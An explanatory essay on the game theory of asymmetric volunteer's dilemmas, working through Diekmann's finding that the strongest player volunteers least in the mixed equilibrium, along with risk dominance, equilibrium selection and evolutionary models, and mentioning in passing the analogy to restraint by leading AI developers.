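# Asymmetric volunteer's dilemmas and whether the strongest player should bear restraint

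## What is a volunteer's dilemma, and what makes a player strong?

A volunteer's dilemma is a game in which one player has to make a sacrifice so that everyone escapes a bad outcome, and each player would rather somebody else made it. Diekmann (1993) gives a simple case in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*. Three bystanders see someone drowning in a lake. One rescuer is enough, but only one of the three can swim. The other two could also go in, at much greater danger to themselves.

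Most people would expect the swimmer to jump. Game theory supports that answer, but it also supports something close to the opposite. The disagreement matters beyond this example because people argue similarly about restraint, saying that if somebody has to hold back for everyone's sake, perhaps it should be whoever is strongest. Some apply this argument to the company or state that leads in artificial intelligence. Whether it carries over depends on what the game assumes and on what "strongest" means in the game, which differs somewhat from its ordinary meaning.

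### The game

Diekmann, a sociologist, had introduced the game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) for groups of identical players. He connected it with diffusion of responsibility, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968: the more bystanders at an emergency, the less inclined each is to help.

There are N players, and each decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. Volunteering costs K. If at least one player volunteers, everybody receives a benefit worth U, including those who did nothing. If nobody volunteers, everybody gets zero. The only condition on the numbers is that U is greater than K and K is greater than zero. One player's payoffs then look like this:

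| | Nobody else volunteers | At least one other player volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer** | U − K | U − K |
| **Do not volunteer** | 0 | U |

If the benefit is 10 and the cost of volunteering is 4, a volunteer ends up with 6 whatever the others do. A player who stays out takes a risk, getting 10 if someone else volunteers and nothing if no one does. Enjoying the benefit while someone else bears the cost is called free-riding, and it is the best result any player can have.

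This makes the game different from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In a volunteer's dilemma, the best choice depends on what the others do. A completely selfish player will free-ride if someone else is going to volunteer, and will volunteer if nobody else is, since 6 is better than 0. So a player doesn't need to be altruistic to volunteer, but does need to believe that the others probably won't.

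A second volunteer is also wasted in this game, because each volunteer bears the full cost and one is enough to save the victim. If all the players volunteer, each ends up with U − K, which any one of them could have secured alone. For this reason, Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing 'Cooperation' and 'Defection' in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, objects to the common practice of calling volunteering "cooperation" and staying out "defection".

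*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) analyses a version in which the cost of volunteering drops steeply as more players volunteer, as it might in a military coalition. In that version, a bigger group can be more likely to produce the benefit if the cost is low enough, even though each member has less reason to volunteer. In the basic game, extra volunteers don't lower the cost, and the difficulty is to get one volunteer and preferably no more.

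### Pure and mixed equilibria

To work out what players might do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines this as an outcome in which no player would have done better by changing only their own move. Such an outcome is stable, but it need not be fair or good for the group.

With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4, an outcome is stable only when exactly one player volunteers. The volunteer would fall from 6 to 0 by quitting, and a free-rider would fall from 10 to 6 by joining in. If nobody volunteers, any player could raise their own payoff from 0 to 6 by volunteering. If two or more volunteer, any one of them could go from 6 to 10 by dropping out.

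Any of the N players could be the one who volunteers, so there are N equilibria of this sort. Game theorists call them pure because every player makes a definite choice. At the lake there are three: the swimmer goes in alone, or the first non-swimmer does, or the second. (This assumes that even a non-swimmer would rather take the risk than watch the victim drown, as the condition on U and K requires.) It is absurd for a non-swimmer to flounder towards the victim while the swimmer stands on the bank, but this is still an equilibrium, because a selfish swimmer who is sure that somebody else is going in does best by staying out.

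With only two players, the game is a form of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face. Swerving corresponds to volunteering. An introduction to the game from Stanford University scores a crash as 0 for each driver, swerving alone as 1, driving straight while the other swerves as 3, and both swerving as 2 each. The only difference between the games is that a driver who swerves does better if the other driver swerves too, whereas a volunteer gets U − K either way. In the pure equilibria of both games, exactly one player gives way, and each player would prefer it to be the other.

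Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, describes the larger game as "chicken with collective interactions". All the players share a single outcome rather than playing a series of two-player games, and one player giving way settles that outcome for everyone.

The players disagree about which of the several pure equilibria they want. A fair lottery would help. If three equal players drew lots and the loser volunteered, there would always be exactly one volunteer, and each player's expected payoff would be 10 minus a third of 4, or about 8.7. But in the basic game, players have no way to set up a lottery together or ensure that the loser honours the result. Diekmann concluded in 1985 that theory could give a definite answer about which strategy is rational only if the players were free to communicate.

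Players who can't communicate may be unable to predict what the others will do. A mixed equilibrium is a stable outcome of this kind, in which at least two players volunteer with some probability between 0 and 1. If all of them do, the equilibrium is fully mixed. The probability can describe a player choosing at random, how often people in that position volunteer, or how unsure the others are about what a particular person will do.

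Suppose two equal players each volunteer with probability 0.6, again with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4. A player who volunteers gets 6 for certain, and a player who free-rides has a 60% chance of getting 10, which is also worth 6 on average. Neither player can gain by changing their probability of volunteering, so the outcome is stable. But it isn't a good outcome, because 16% of the time neither volunteers and both get nothing, and 36% of the time both volunteer when one would have been enough. Exactly one volunteers the remaining 48% of the time. On average each player gets 6, no more than they would get by always volunteering.

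Among equal players in this kind of equilibrium, each player is less likely to volunteer as the group grows, because each relies more on the others. According to Raub, experiments often support this, but they tend not to support the prediction that larger groups will more often end up with no volunteer.

### Unequal players

The bystanders at the lake are not equal. In his 1993 paper, Diekmann lets costs and benefits differ between players, and he calls a player "strong" if they have either a lower cost or a greater interest in the benefit.

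A player's stake is how much more benefit they get if someone acts than if nobody does. In the basic game, the stake is U. Dividing the cost of acting by the stake combines the two in a single number, the cost ratio K/U, which always lies between 0 and 1.

Volunteering yields U − K for certain, while free-riding yields U unless nobody else acts. The expected loss from free-riding is therefore U multiplied by the chance that nobody else acts. A player should volunteer when this loss is greater than K, which means when the chance that nobody else will act is higher than K/U. With a stake of 10, that threshold is 40% if the cost is 4 and 10% if the cost is 1. In the second case, the player should act even when fairly confident that someone else will. The lower a player's cost ratio, K/U, the stronger the player.

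*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) instead defines the strongest player as the one with the largest difference between U and K. In its experiment, both measures give the same ranking, because everyone's stake was 50 and the costs were either 25 or 35. When stakes vary, the difference and the ratio can rank players differently. A player with a cost of 4 and a stake of 10 has a difference of 6 and a ratio of 0.4. A player with a cost of 10 and a stake of 20 has a larger difference, 10, but also a higher ratio, 0.5, and so needs to be more worried that no one else will act before doing so. The ratio is the better guide to what a player will do. Unlike the difference, it also stays the same if one player's gains and losses are counted in different units.

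### Three things "strongest" can mean

In ordinary speech, the strongest player might be the one who can act at the lowest cost, like the swimmer. In Diekmann's other example, one firm has undercut a cartel's agreed price and another firm has to punish it. All the loyal firms want the price restored, but one of them can punish at the lowest cost. This sense of strength agrees with the game because, at equal stakes, a lower cost means a lower ratio.

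"Strong" could also refer to the player with the largest stake. If the person in the water is the child of one of the non-swimmers, that parent swims no better than before but has far more to lose if nobody goes in. If the parent's cost is still 4 and the stake rises from 10 to 20, the ratio of cost to stake falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which makes the parent a stronger player in the game. This would be an odd use of "stronger" in everyday language, since the parent only has more to lose.

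The third sense of strength is the ability to survive the bad outcome, which makes a player weak in the game. Many people probably have this sense in mind when they call a state or a company strong, meaning that it has reserves and can absorb a loss that would ruin others.

This is because the stake is the difference between a player's full payoff and its payoff when nobody volunteers, so it shrinks when the disaster hurts less. In Archetti's version of the game, animals in a group see a predator coming. An animal that stays silent while another gives the alarm keeps its full payoff, and one that gives the alarm loses part of it. If they all stay silent, each suffers the damage of an attack, and that damage is the stake.

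Now suppose two of the animals differ in toughness. One would lose 10 in an attack and the other only 5, and either would lose 4 by giving the alarm. The fragile animal has a stake of 10 and a ratio of 0.4, so it should call out if there is more than a 40% chance that the rest will stay silent. The tough one has a stake of 5 and a ratio of 0.8, so it should call out only if that chance is above 80%. An animal tough enough to lose only 3 in an attack would not be in a volunteer's dilemma, because it would lose more by calling than by being attacked.

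Real-world power often combines several of these things, and they can have opposite effects. If the tough animal could also give the alarm at half the usual cost, its ratio would be 2 divided by 5, or 0.4, the same as the fragile animal's. We therefore can't tell whether a player is strong in a volunteer's dilemma just from its being big, rich or hard to hurt. Its strength depends on what acting would cost it and how much worse off it would be if nobody acted.

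In the lake example, if all three bystanders have the same stake in the victim's survival, the swimmer is clearly the strong player because their cost is lowest. In one pure equilibrium the swimmer jumps and the other two stay on the bank, as nearly everyone would expect. But if the three costs are not too far apart, there is also a fully mixed equilibrium in which the swimmer is the least likely of the three to jump. Diekmann called this result "very paradoxical". Both outcomes are equilibria because no bystander could do better by changing their behaviour alone.

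## Why does the strongest player volunteer least in the mixed equilibrium?

Although a player with a low cost ratio should volunteer even when fairly confident that somebody else will, the strongest player volunteers least in the fully mixed equilibrium. This is because the chance that somebody else will act is highest for the strongest player and lowest for the weakest.

Diekmann derives the result algebraically from a condition that applies to anyone who randomises. A selfish player will volunteer with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only if volunteering and staying out are worth exactly the same to that player. If volunteering were worth slightly more, the player would always volunteer, and if it were worth slightly less, the player never would.

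### Two players

Suppose two players each get a benefit of 10 if somebody acts. Volunteering costs the strong player 3 and the weak player 5, so their cost ratios are 0.3 and 0.5.

The strong player gets 7 for certain by volunteering. Staying out yields 10 if the weak player volunteers and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 7 on average only if the weak player volunteers 70% of the time. The weak player must therefore stay out 30% of the time, which equals the strong player's cost ratio of 0.3. Volunteering gives the weak player 5, so by the same reasoning the strong player must volunteer half the time.

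With two players, each player's probability of staying out equals the other's cost ratio. The strong player volunteers 50% of the time and the weak player 70%.

In the mixed equilibrium, a player's own cost doesn't affect how often that player volunteers. If the strong player's cost falls from 3 to 1, the strong player still volunteers half the time, but the weak player volunteers 90% of the time instead of 70%. At the lower cost, the strong player is indifferent between volunteering and not volunteering only if the weak player volunteers more often.

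Political scientists have argued over the same feature of mixed equilibria in the case of speeding. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), Tsebelis contrasts a driver in a hurry with somebody deciding whether to go out without an umbrella, because the police respond to what people decide and the weather doesn't. He calls treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". In a mixed equilibrium, a heavier fine changes the driver's payoffs and therefore how often the police need to patrol, but drivers speed as often as before. Weissing and Ostrom, in *Crime and Punishment* (1991), judged that his critique of policy analysis had survived the many commentaries on it. But Tsebelis was writing about games whose only equilibrium is mixed, whereas a volunteer's dilemma always has as many pure equilibria as players.

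### Three or more players

In a larger group, what matters to each player is the chance that all the others stay out. Write q for a player's probability of staying out. Player i is indifferent when the chance that nobody else acts is exactly at the threshold for volunteering, the player's own cost ratio:

the product of everyone else's q = K_i / U_i

If we multiply both sides by player i's own q, the left side becomes the chance that nobody in the group acts, and the right side becomes q_i × K_i/U_i. The chance that nobody acts is the same whichever player we start from, so a player with a smaller cost ratio K_i/U_i must have a larger q. The strongest player has the smallest cost ratio and therefore volunteers least.

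Finding the actual probabilities takes one more step. There are N equations like the one above, one per player, and each player's q appears in all of them except that player's own. Multiplying them all together gives the chance that nobody acts, raised to the power N − 1, on one side and the product of all the cost ratios on the other. Take the root, divide by the player's own cost ratio, and the result is Diekmann's formula:

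q_i = (U_i/K_i) × [product of all K_j/U_j]^(1/(N−1))

In an example with three players, each has a stake of 10, and their costs are 3, 4 and 5. The product of their cost-to-stake ratios is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, and its square root is about 0.245. Dividing this root by each player's ratio gives that player's probability of staying out.

| Player's cost | Chance that both others stay out | Probability of staying out | Probability of volunteering | Average payoff |
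|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 5 |

At least one player volunteers about 75.5% of the time. The strongest player is the sole volunteer in 5.5% of cases, while the weakest is the sole volunteer in 25.5%. In 29% of cases two or more players volunteer, so at least one of them wastes the effort.

With three players, a player's own cost does affect how often that player volunteers, but a lower cost makes them volunteer less. If the strongest player's cost, the lowest of the three, falls from 3 to 2.5, that player volunteers 11% of the time instead of 18%. The other two make up for it by volunteering more often, rising from 39% to 44% and from 51% to 55%.

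The victim is more likely to get help if the strongest player leaves before the emergency. The other two are then in a two-player game, in which the player with a cost of 4 stays out 50% of the time and the player with a cost of 5 stays out 40% of the time. Both stay out 20% of the time, so somebody acts in 80% of cases.

### What the group loses

The three payoffs in the table add up to 18. If the strongest player acts alone, the total is 27, and even if the weakest acts alone, it is 25. Most of the gap between 18 and 27 comes from the cases in which nobody acts, which lower the total by 7.35 on average. The other 1.65 comes from volunteering by players with higher costs or by more players than necessary.

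The two weaker players bear all of that loss. If the strongest player acts alone, that player gets 7 and the others get 10 each. In the mixed equilibrium, the strongest player still gets 7, but the others get 6 and 5. The same pattern holds for other values of U and K, because every player in the mixed equilibrium is indifferent between volunteering and staying out. Volunteering always gives a player U minus their own K, so that is each player's expected payoff.

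Diekmann also explains the paradox through the payoff each player can guarantee by volunteering, which is 7 for the strongest and 5 for the weakest. In the mixed equilibrium, staying out must have the same expected payoff, so the probability that at least one other player volunteers must be 70% for the strongest player and 50% for the weakest. The weakest player's group of others includes the strongest player in place of the weakest, so its lower probability means that the strongest volunteers less often.

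This analysis assumes that all players know one another's costs. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study games in which players may have different costs and each knows only their own. If the players differ in nothing else and all follow the same rule, each faces the same chance that nobody else will act. A player then volunteers if their cost ratio is below that chance, so the low-cost players act and the paradox disappears. Battaglini and Palfrey also find that average welfare always rises with group size, and that in very large groups every player expects to do about as well as a lone player with the lowest possible cost. By contrast, in the mixed equilibrium with known costs, a player with a cost of 5 averages 5 in a group of any size.

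The mixed equilibrium can also do better than the pure one if extra volunteers are useful. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, Rabah Amir, Dominika Machowska and Jingwen Tian set the benefit at 1 and the cost to each volunteer at c if one player volunteers, c² if two do and c³ if three do. If c is 0.2, a lone volunteer bears a cost of 0.2, but two volunteers bear only 0.04 each. Each pure equilibrium still has exactly one volunteer, because a free-rider would rather bear no cost than 0.04.

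With two players and a cost c of 0.2, the pure equilibrium gives the pair a total payoff of 1.80. In the mixed equilibrium, each player volunteers about 95% of the time, and the total is about 1.90. Both players usually volunteer, which is the best possible outcome here, worth 1.92. For two players, the mixed equilibrium does better whenever c is below about 0.38. For larger groups, *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* relies on simulations, in which the mixed equilibrium does better only if both the cost and the group are small. The mixed equilibrium is also fairer, since all players have the same expected payoff and no single volunteer carries the whole cost.

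The players in that model are all equal, so we can't use it to decide whether the strongest should leave volunteering to others. It does show that the waste in the ordinary mixed equilibrium depends on second volunteers contributing nothing.

### When the fully mixed equilibrium disappears

Diekmann's formula sometimes gives a probability greater than 1, and then there is no fully mixed equilibrium. This can't happen with two players, because each one's probability of staying out is the other's cost ratio, which is always below 1. With three or more players, it happens when one player is much stronger than the rest.

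If the lowest cost in the example falls to 2 while the others stay at 4 and 5, the strongest player's probability of staying out rises to 1. The other two then stay out with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so there is a 20% chance that neither acts. With a stake of 10, the strongest player's expected loss from staying out is 2, the same as the cost of volunteering, so the player is indifferent between the two.

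If the strongest player's cost falls any further, they would rather act than accept a 20% chance of disaster. But if they are certain to act, the other two have no reason to volunteer, so no set of probabilities leaves all three indifferent between volunteering and not. The strongest player volunteers less and less as their advantage grows, but only up to the point where the mixed equilibrium stops existing.

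In a group of three or more, the fully mixed equilibrium exists only if the lowest cost ratio, raised to the power N − 2, is greater than the product of all the other cost ratios. We only need to check the strongest player, whose probability of staying out is the first to reach 1. With three players the power is 1, so in the example the lowest ratio has to be more than 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, prove a condition for groups with only two kinds of player, strong and weak. If there are w weak players, and the subscripts S and W stand for strong and weak, the fully mixed equilibrium exists if and only if

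(U_W/K_W)^w > (U_S/K_S)^(w−1)

In this form, the condition doesn't include the number of strong players. It always holds with one weak player, because the right side is then 1. Each additional weak player multiplies the right side by a larger factor than the left, so the condition eventually fails.

Diekmann's own example is close to the point where the fully mixed equilibrium stops existing. One strong player has a cost of 4, the others have a cost of 5, and everyone's stake is 10. In a group of two, the strong player volunteers half the time. In a group of five, the strong player volunteers less than 1% of the time and each weak player about 20%. If a sixth player, also weak, joined, this equilibrium would no longer exist. The difference between 4 and 5 is modest, so in all but small groups the fully mixed equilibrium requires players to have nearly equal costs. Martin Osborne's game theory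 textbook includes an exercise with a similar result about witnesses to a crime. It shows that if their costs of calling the police are close enough, there is an equilibrium in which each witness calls with a probability between zero and one.

When the fully mixed equilibrium no longer exists, other equilibria remain in which some players randomise and the rest never volunteer. Suppose the costs are 1, 4 and 5. In one such equilibrium, the two players with the lowest costs randomise as they would if the third weren't there. The strongest volunteers 60% of the time, the middle player 90%, and the weakest never. The strongest still volunteers less often than the other player who randomises, but no longer volunteers least overall.

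Kawagoe and colleagues state that if you take the fully mixed equilibrium of a smaller group and add any number of players who are certain to stay out, you get an equilibrium of the larger group. This is right if at least one strong player is randomising, but it can fail if only weak players are. Suppose two weak players, with costs of 5 and stakes of 10, each stay out half the time, so there is a 25% chance that neither acts. A strong player with a cost of 2 and the same stake would volunteer whenever that chance exceeds 20%, their ratio of cost to stake, so they won't stay out. The proof relies on the existence condition above, which isn't guaranteed when all those randomising are weak. With two weak players randomising, a strong player will stay out only if their cost ratio is at least the square of the weak players' ratio.

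### What the probabilities mean

Most people at first think the result must be wrong, because it implies that a drowning victim would be relying mainly on the bystanders who can't swim. Diekmann himself doubted that real people would behave this way, and in his experiments with pairs of players they didn't. He also cites Wittman's *Counter-intuitive results in game theory* (1985), an earlier critique of such results in two-player games.

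In this equilibrium, the swimmer is indifferent between jumping in and staying on the bank, and could jump every time without being worse off. The result seems absurd partly because we read the probabilities as motives, as if the swimmer were thinking "I swim well, so I'll leave this to the others". The 18% is the probability of jumping that makes the other two indifferent about volunteering. If they thought the swimmer more likely to jump than that, they would stop volunteering.

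This also means that the swimmer has no reason to prefer volunteering with a probability of exactly 18%, since any other probability would give the same expected payoff. One interpretation of the equilibrium doesn't require anyone to randomise. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) describes a large population for each role in the game, with one person drawn at random from each population whenever the game is played. If 18% of swimmers always jump and 82% never do, the other bystanders face the same odds as they would with a swimmer who chose at random. The probability then describes how common each habit is.

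Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, go further and treat the probabilities as beliefs. Each player makes a definite choice, and the mixture represents the other players' uncertainty about that choice. They say their approach concerns what players do and believe: "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what." On this reading, the swimmer may have firmly decided to jump, since the equilibrium requires only that the other two think this unlikely.

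This is a good reply to the objection that the equilibrium gives strong players perverse motives. But it does little to make the equilibrium more believable, because the beliefs are nearly as odd as those motives.

Aumann and Brandenburger show what knowledge would be enough to put players in the equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the other's payoffs and beliefs and knows that the other is rational. With three or more, their result also requires a common prior, meaning that the players' probability estimates differ only because their information differs. The beliefs must also be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players could reach the equilibrium by accident. Aumann and Brandenburger accept that knowing what others will do is a strong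 assumption. As an example of knowing what others believe, they suggest that a car buyer might know the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her, but they say they don't want to make too much of it.

Three strangers on a lake shore have no such statistics. Both non-swimmers would somehow have to conclude that the swimmer is the least likely of the three to go in, and settle on the same probability. Small errors also matter. Suppose the swimmer has a cost of 3, and the other two hold the slightly more natural belief that the swimmer's chance of jumping is 20% instead of 18%, while their beliefs about each other stay the same. The player with a cost of 4 now sees a 39% chance that nobody else will act, just under the 40% needed to make volunteering worthwhile. The player with a cost of 5 sees a 49% chance and needs 50%. Both now prefer to stay on the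 bank, and a swimmer who realises this will jump, as everyone expected in the first place.

Kawagoe and colleagues are more sympathetic to the prediction. They point to the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man and a Samaritan stops to help, although hostility between Samaritans and Israelites made helping more costly for him. They also note that disaster victims often get help from people who live far away. High-cost players do sometimes volunteer, but the parable is weak support for this equilibrium. The priest and the Levite have gone by the time the Samaritan arrives, so he has no reason to expect anyone else to help. Even a selfish player in his position would help if the cost was lower than the stake.

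Expecting players to end up in the mixed equilibrium also needs a justification, since pure equilibria are available. Rasmusen (2005) notes that many modellers prefer pure equilibria where they exist because mixed strategies are less intuitive. There is a good argument for the mixed equilibrium when players are identical, because nothing marks out one of them as the volunteer, and a theory that treats them identically has to give them all the same probability of volunteering. When players are unequal, the inequality itself can mark someone out. Osborne observes that when the witnesses to a crime differ, an equilibrium in which one particular person calls the police may be compelling, and he gives the example of a norm that the oldest person calls. The cost of volunteering, unlike age, affects the payoffs in his game, and at the lake everyone can see who is able to swim.

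## Which player does theory expect to act?

People who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people who have to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place might both go to Grand Central Terminal, because each thinks the other will look there. Game theorists call such an option a focal point.

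Diekmann applies the idea to unequal volunteers. The strongest player stands out by having the lowest cost, so he thinks it more realistic that this player will act and the others will leave it to that player.

The strongest player does no better under this arrangement than in the mixed equilibrium, while the weaker players gain. Diekmann calls this the "strength of weakness", because weak players in effect exploit strong ones. A strong player could refuse to be what he calls the "rational hero", but would get nothing if nobody else stepped in.

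We can't tell from Schelling's idea which clue people will notice. The players might look to whoever has the lowest cost, but they might also look to the oldest, the nearest, or whoever volunteered last time. At the lake, one bystander might be the only swimmer and another the victim's parent. If each expects the other to go in, neither does. A difference between costs of 4 and 5 is much less striking than one between someone who can swim and someone who can't.

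### Risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to pick out a single equilibrium for every game from its formal structure alone, without relying on what people happen to notice. One of their tools, risk dominance, compares two equilibria by how much the players would lose by deviating from each. In a two-player game, you multiply the two players' losses for each equilibrium, and the one with the larger product risk-dominates the other.

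Take two players who each have a stake of 10 and whose costs are 4 and 5:

| Equilibrium | Strong player's loss from deviating | Weak player's loss from deviating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player acts | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Weak player acts | 4 | 5 | 20 |

When only the strong player acts, the strong player would lose 6 by quitting (from 6 to 0) and the weak player would lose 5 by joining in (from 10 to 5). The product of these losses is 30. When only the weak player acts, the weak player would lose 5 by quitting (from 5 to 0) and the strong player would lose 4 by joining in (from 10 to 6), which gives a product of 20. The equilibrium in which the strong player acts is risk-dominant because its product is larger.

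One reason to multiply the losses is that the products measure how many different beliefs would lead the players to each equilibrium. The strong player should volunteer if the chance that the weak player stays out is above 40%, and the weak player should volunteer if the chance that the strong player stays out is above 50%. Suppose we have no idea what either player believes about the other, and treat every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Then 30% of the time (60% × 50%) the strong player will want to volunteer and the weak player will want to stay out. The reverse happens 20% of the time (40% × 50%). In the other half of cases, either both volunteer or neither does.

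So risk dominance favours the strong player acting here, but only moderately. If the strong player's cost falls to 1, the products are 45 and 5, which favours that outcome much more clearly.

Kawagoe and colleagues show that when players differ in both stakes and costs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which the player with the lower ratio of cost to stake acts. This isn't always the player with the lower cost. Suppose the swimmer has a cost of 4 and a stake of 10, while the victim's parent has a cost of 5 and a stake of 20. The product of the two players' losses from deviating is 6 × 5 = 30 in the equilibrium where the swimmer acts and 15 × 4 = 60 in the one where the parent acts, so risk dominance favours the parent.

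For larger groups, Kawagoe and colleagues use a method from the economist Werner Güth. You take two equilibria, find the players who behave differently in them, and hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. In a volunteer's dilemma, only two players ever differ between two pure equilibria: the one who volunteers in the first and the one who volunteers in the second. The rest stay out in both. What remains is a two-player game, and the calculation goes as before. (In games where more than two players differ, Güth's method repeats the calculation for each pair and multiplies the results.)

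With three players whose stakes are 10 and whose costs are 3, 4 and 5, the equilibrium in which the strongest player acts scores 28 against 18 for the middle player's equilibrium, and 35 against 15 for the weakest player's. Adding players doesn't change these scores, so the strongest player's equilibrium scores higher in every comparison, whatever the group's size.

Güth's comparison calls for caution because, in a group of ten, it assumes that eight of the players other than the strongest certainly won't act. In a real group, the strongest player might hold back because any of the nine others could act. The method also compares only strict equilibria, in which every player would lose something by deviating. The mixed equilibrium isn't strict, because each player who randomises is indifferent between acting and staying out, so the method can't be used to show that the strongest player's equilibrium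 beats it. And if two players tie for strongest, the method doesn't determine which of them should act.

These calculations also assume that players care only about their own payoffs. Kawagoe and colleagues consider players who dislike unequal outcomes, using Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, in which a player loses utility in proportion to how far others are ahead. A volunteer always ends up behind the free-riders by the cost of volunteering, so a player who minds this enough would rather let everyone get nothing.

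With a stake of 10 and costs of 4 for the strong player and 5 for the weak player, the weak player refuses to act alone if being one unit behind feels worse than losing one unit, while the strong player refuses only if it feels worse than losing one and a half units. If both players' envy lies between these thresholds, the only pure equilibrium is the one in which the strong player acts alone. If both are more envious than that, nobody acting becomes a stable outcome.

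### Selten and Güth's theorem

Diekmann also relies on a theorem that Selten and Güth published in 1982 about firms deciding whether to enter a market. They used Harsanyi and Selten's theory to prove that the firms with the lowest entry costs enter. Diekmann points out that some volunteer's dilemmas have the same structure, with volunteering in place of entering. The theorem implies that in those dilemmas the player with the lowest cost volunteers and the rest don't.

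The theorem applies only if all players have the same stake, no two players have the same cost, and no two separate pairs of players have the same total cost. It doesn't apply to four players with costs of 3, 4, 5 and 6, because 3 + 6 equals 4 + 5.

Diekmann wanted to study groups with one strong player and several equally weak ones, which the theorem doesn't cover because the weak players' costs are the same. Selten sketched a proof for him for this case. The first step in Harsanyi and Selten's theory is to look for an equilibrium that every player prefers to the alternatives. None of the pure equilibria qualifies, because switching from one to another always makes the new volunteer worse off. The next step is to compare the pure equilibria by risk dominance, and the one in which the strong player acts dominates all the others.

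Selten's sketch also covers the opposite case, in which one player is weaker than the rest, who are equally strong. The equilibrium in which the weak player acts loses every comparison with the other pure equilibria, so the theory sets it aside. In each of the others, one strong player acts alone, but the theory has to treat identical players alike, so it can't choose one of them to volunteer. The remaining possibilities are that the players randomise or that the weak player acts after all. Selten concludes that the weak player acting alone risk-dominates the mixed equilibrium and is therefore the solution.

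At a lake with two equally good swimmers and one non-swimmer, the theory predicts that the non-swimmer would go in. If one of the swimmers became very slightly better than the other, the 1982 theorem would apply and the better swimmer would go in instead. It's hard to believe that real bystanders would behave like this. The example also weakens the theory's support for the idea that the strongest player should act. In Diekmann's case, the strongest player is also the only one who differs from the rest. When the player who differs is not the strongest, Harsanyi and Selten's theory still selects that player.

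### Rare mistakes and reliable volunteers

In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace let players revise their choices repeatedly instead of choosing only once. Players usually choose what is best given what the others are doing, but they sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes that reduce their payoff more are rarer. These mistakes occasionally move the group from one pure equilibrium to another. Myatt and Wallace find that in the equilibrium that prevails in the long run, as mistakes become very rare, the volunteer isn't necessarily the player with the lowest cost of volunteering.

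A two-player example shows how this can happen. Suppose Anna has a cost of 5 and a stake of 9, while Ben has a cost of 10 and a stake of 15. Anna has both the lower cost and the lower ratio of cost to stake (0.56 against Ben's 0.67), so she is the strong player on either measure.

If Anna is volunteering, Ben could take over after either of two mistakes. Anna could stop, which would lower her payoff by 4 and give Ben a reason to step in, or Ben could start, which would lower his payoff by 10 and give Anna a reason to stop. If Ben is volunteering, Anna could take over after he mistakenly stops or she mistakenly starts, and either mistake would lower the payoff of the player who makes it by 5.

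The smallest loss from a mistake that can dislodge Anna as the volunteer is 4, compared with 5 for Ben. When mistakes are very rare, this small difference makes the mistakes that dislodge Anna much more frequent than those that dislodge Ben. Anna's spells of volunteering will therefore be much shorter than Ben's, and Ben will be the volunteer nearly all the time.

Risk dominance gives the opposite answer, because the product is 4 × 10 = 40 for Anna's equilibrium and 5 × 5 = 25 for Ben's. Anna's equilibrium scores high mainly because Ben would lose so much by joining her. But Ben's potential loss doesn't help when the most likely problem is that Anna stops.

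*An Evolutionary Analysis of the Volunteer's Dilemma* calls such high-cost volunteers "reliable" and gives voluntary open-source software as a modern application. A company whose whole business depends on a piece of free software might end up maintaining it, even though another company that uses it occasionally could do the work for less.

In the two-player version, this reversal can't happen if stakes are equal. The lower-cost player loses more by quitting than the other would, and the other player loses more by joining in, so the equilibrium in which the lower-cost player volunteers is harder to disrupt in both ways. Myatt and Wallace similarly find that the cost of providing the good falls, or at least doesn't rise, when the players who value it most also have the lowest costs. The example also depends on comparing Anna's losses with Ben's in the same units. The cost ratio doesn't require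 this comparison. If Ben were more careless than Anna, the answer could change again.

### Where evolution starts

Biologists use the volunteer's dilemma to study animals that don't reason about equilibria. In their models, behaviour that brings higher payoffs becomes more common. *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma* (He, Wang and Li, 2014) finds that either strong or weak individuals can end up producing the public good, depending on how they behave at the start.

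The earlier example, with costs of 4 and 5 and a stake of 10, shows why. In the mixed equilibrium, the strong player volunteers 50% of the time and the weak player 60%. We can extend this to two large populations, one of strong animals and one of weak, where one animal from each meets at random.

If more than 50% of the strong animals and fewer than 60% of the weak ones volunteer at first, the strong do better by volunteering and the weak do better by free-riding. Both behaviors spread until only the strong volunteer. Likewise, if fewer than 50% of the strong and more than 60% of the weak volunteer at first, eventually only the weak volunteer. From other starting points, the outcome depends on which population changes faster.

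These two sets of starting points cover 30% and 20% of all possibilities, the same numbers as in the risk dominance calculation. So a random start gives the strong player an advantage but doesn't rule out the other result.

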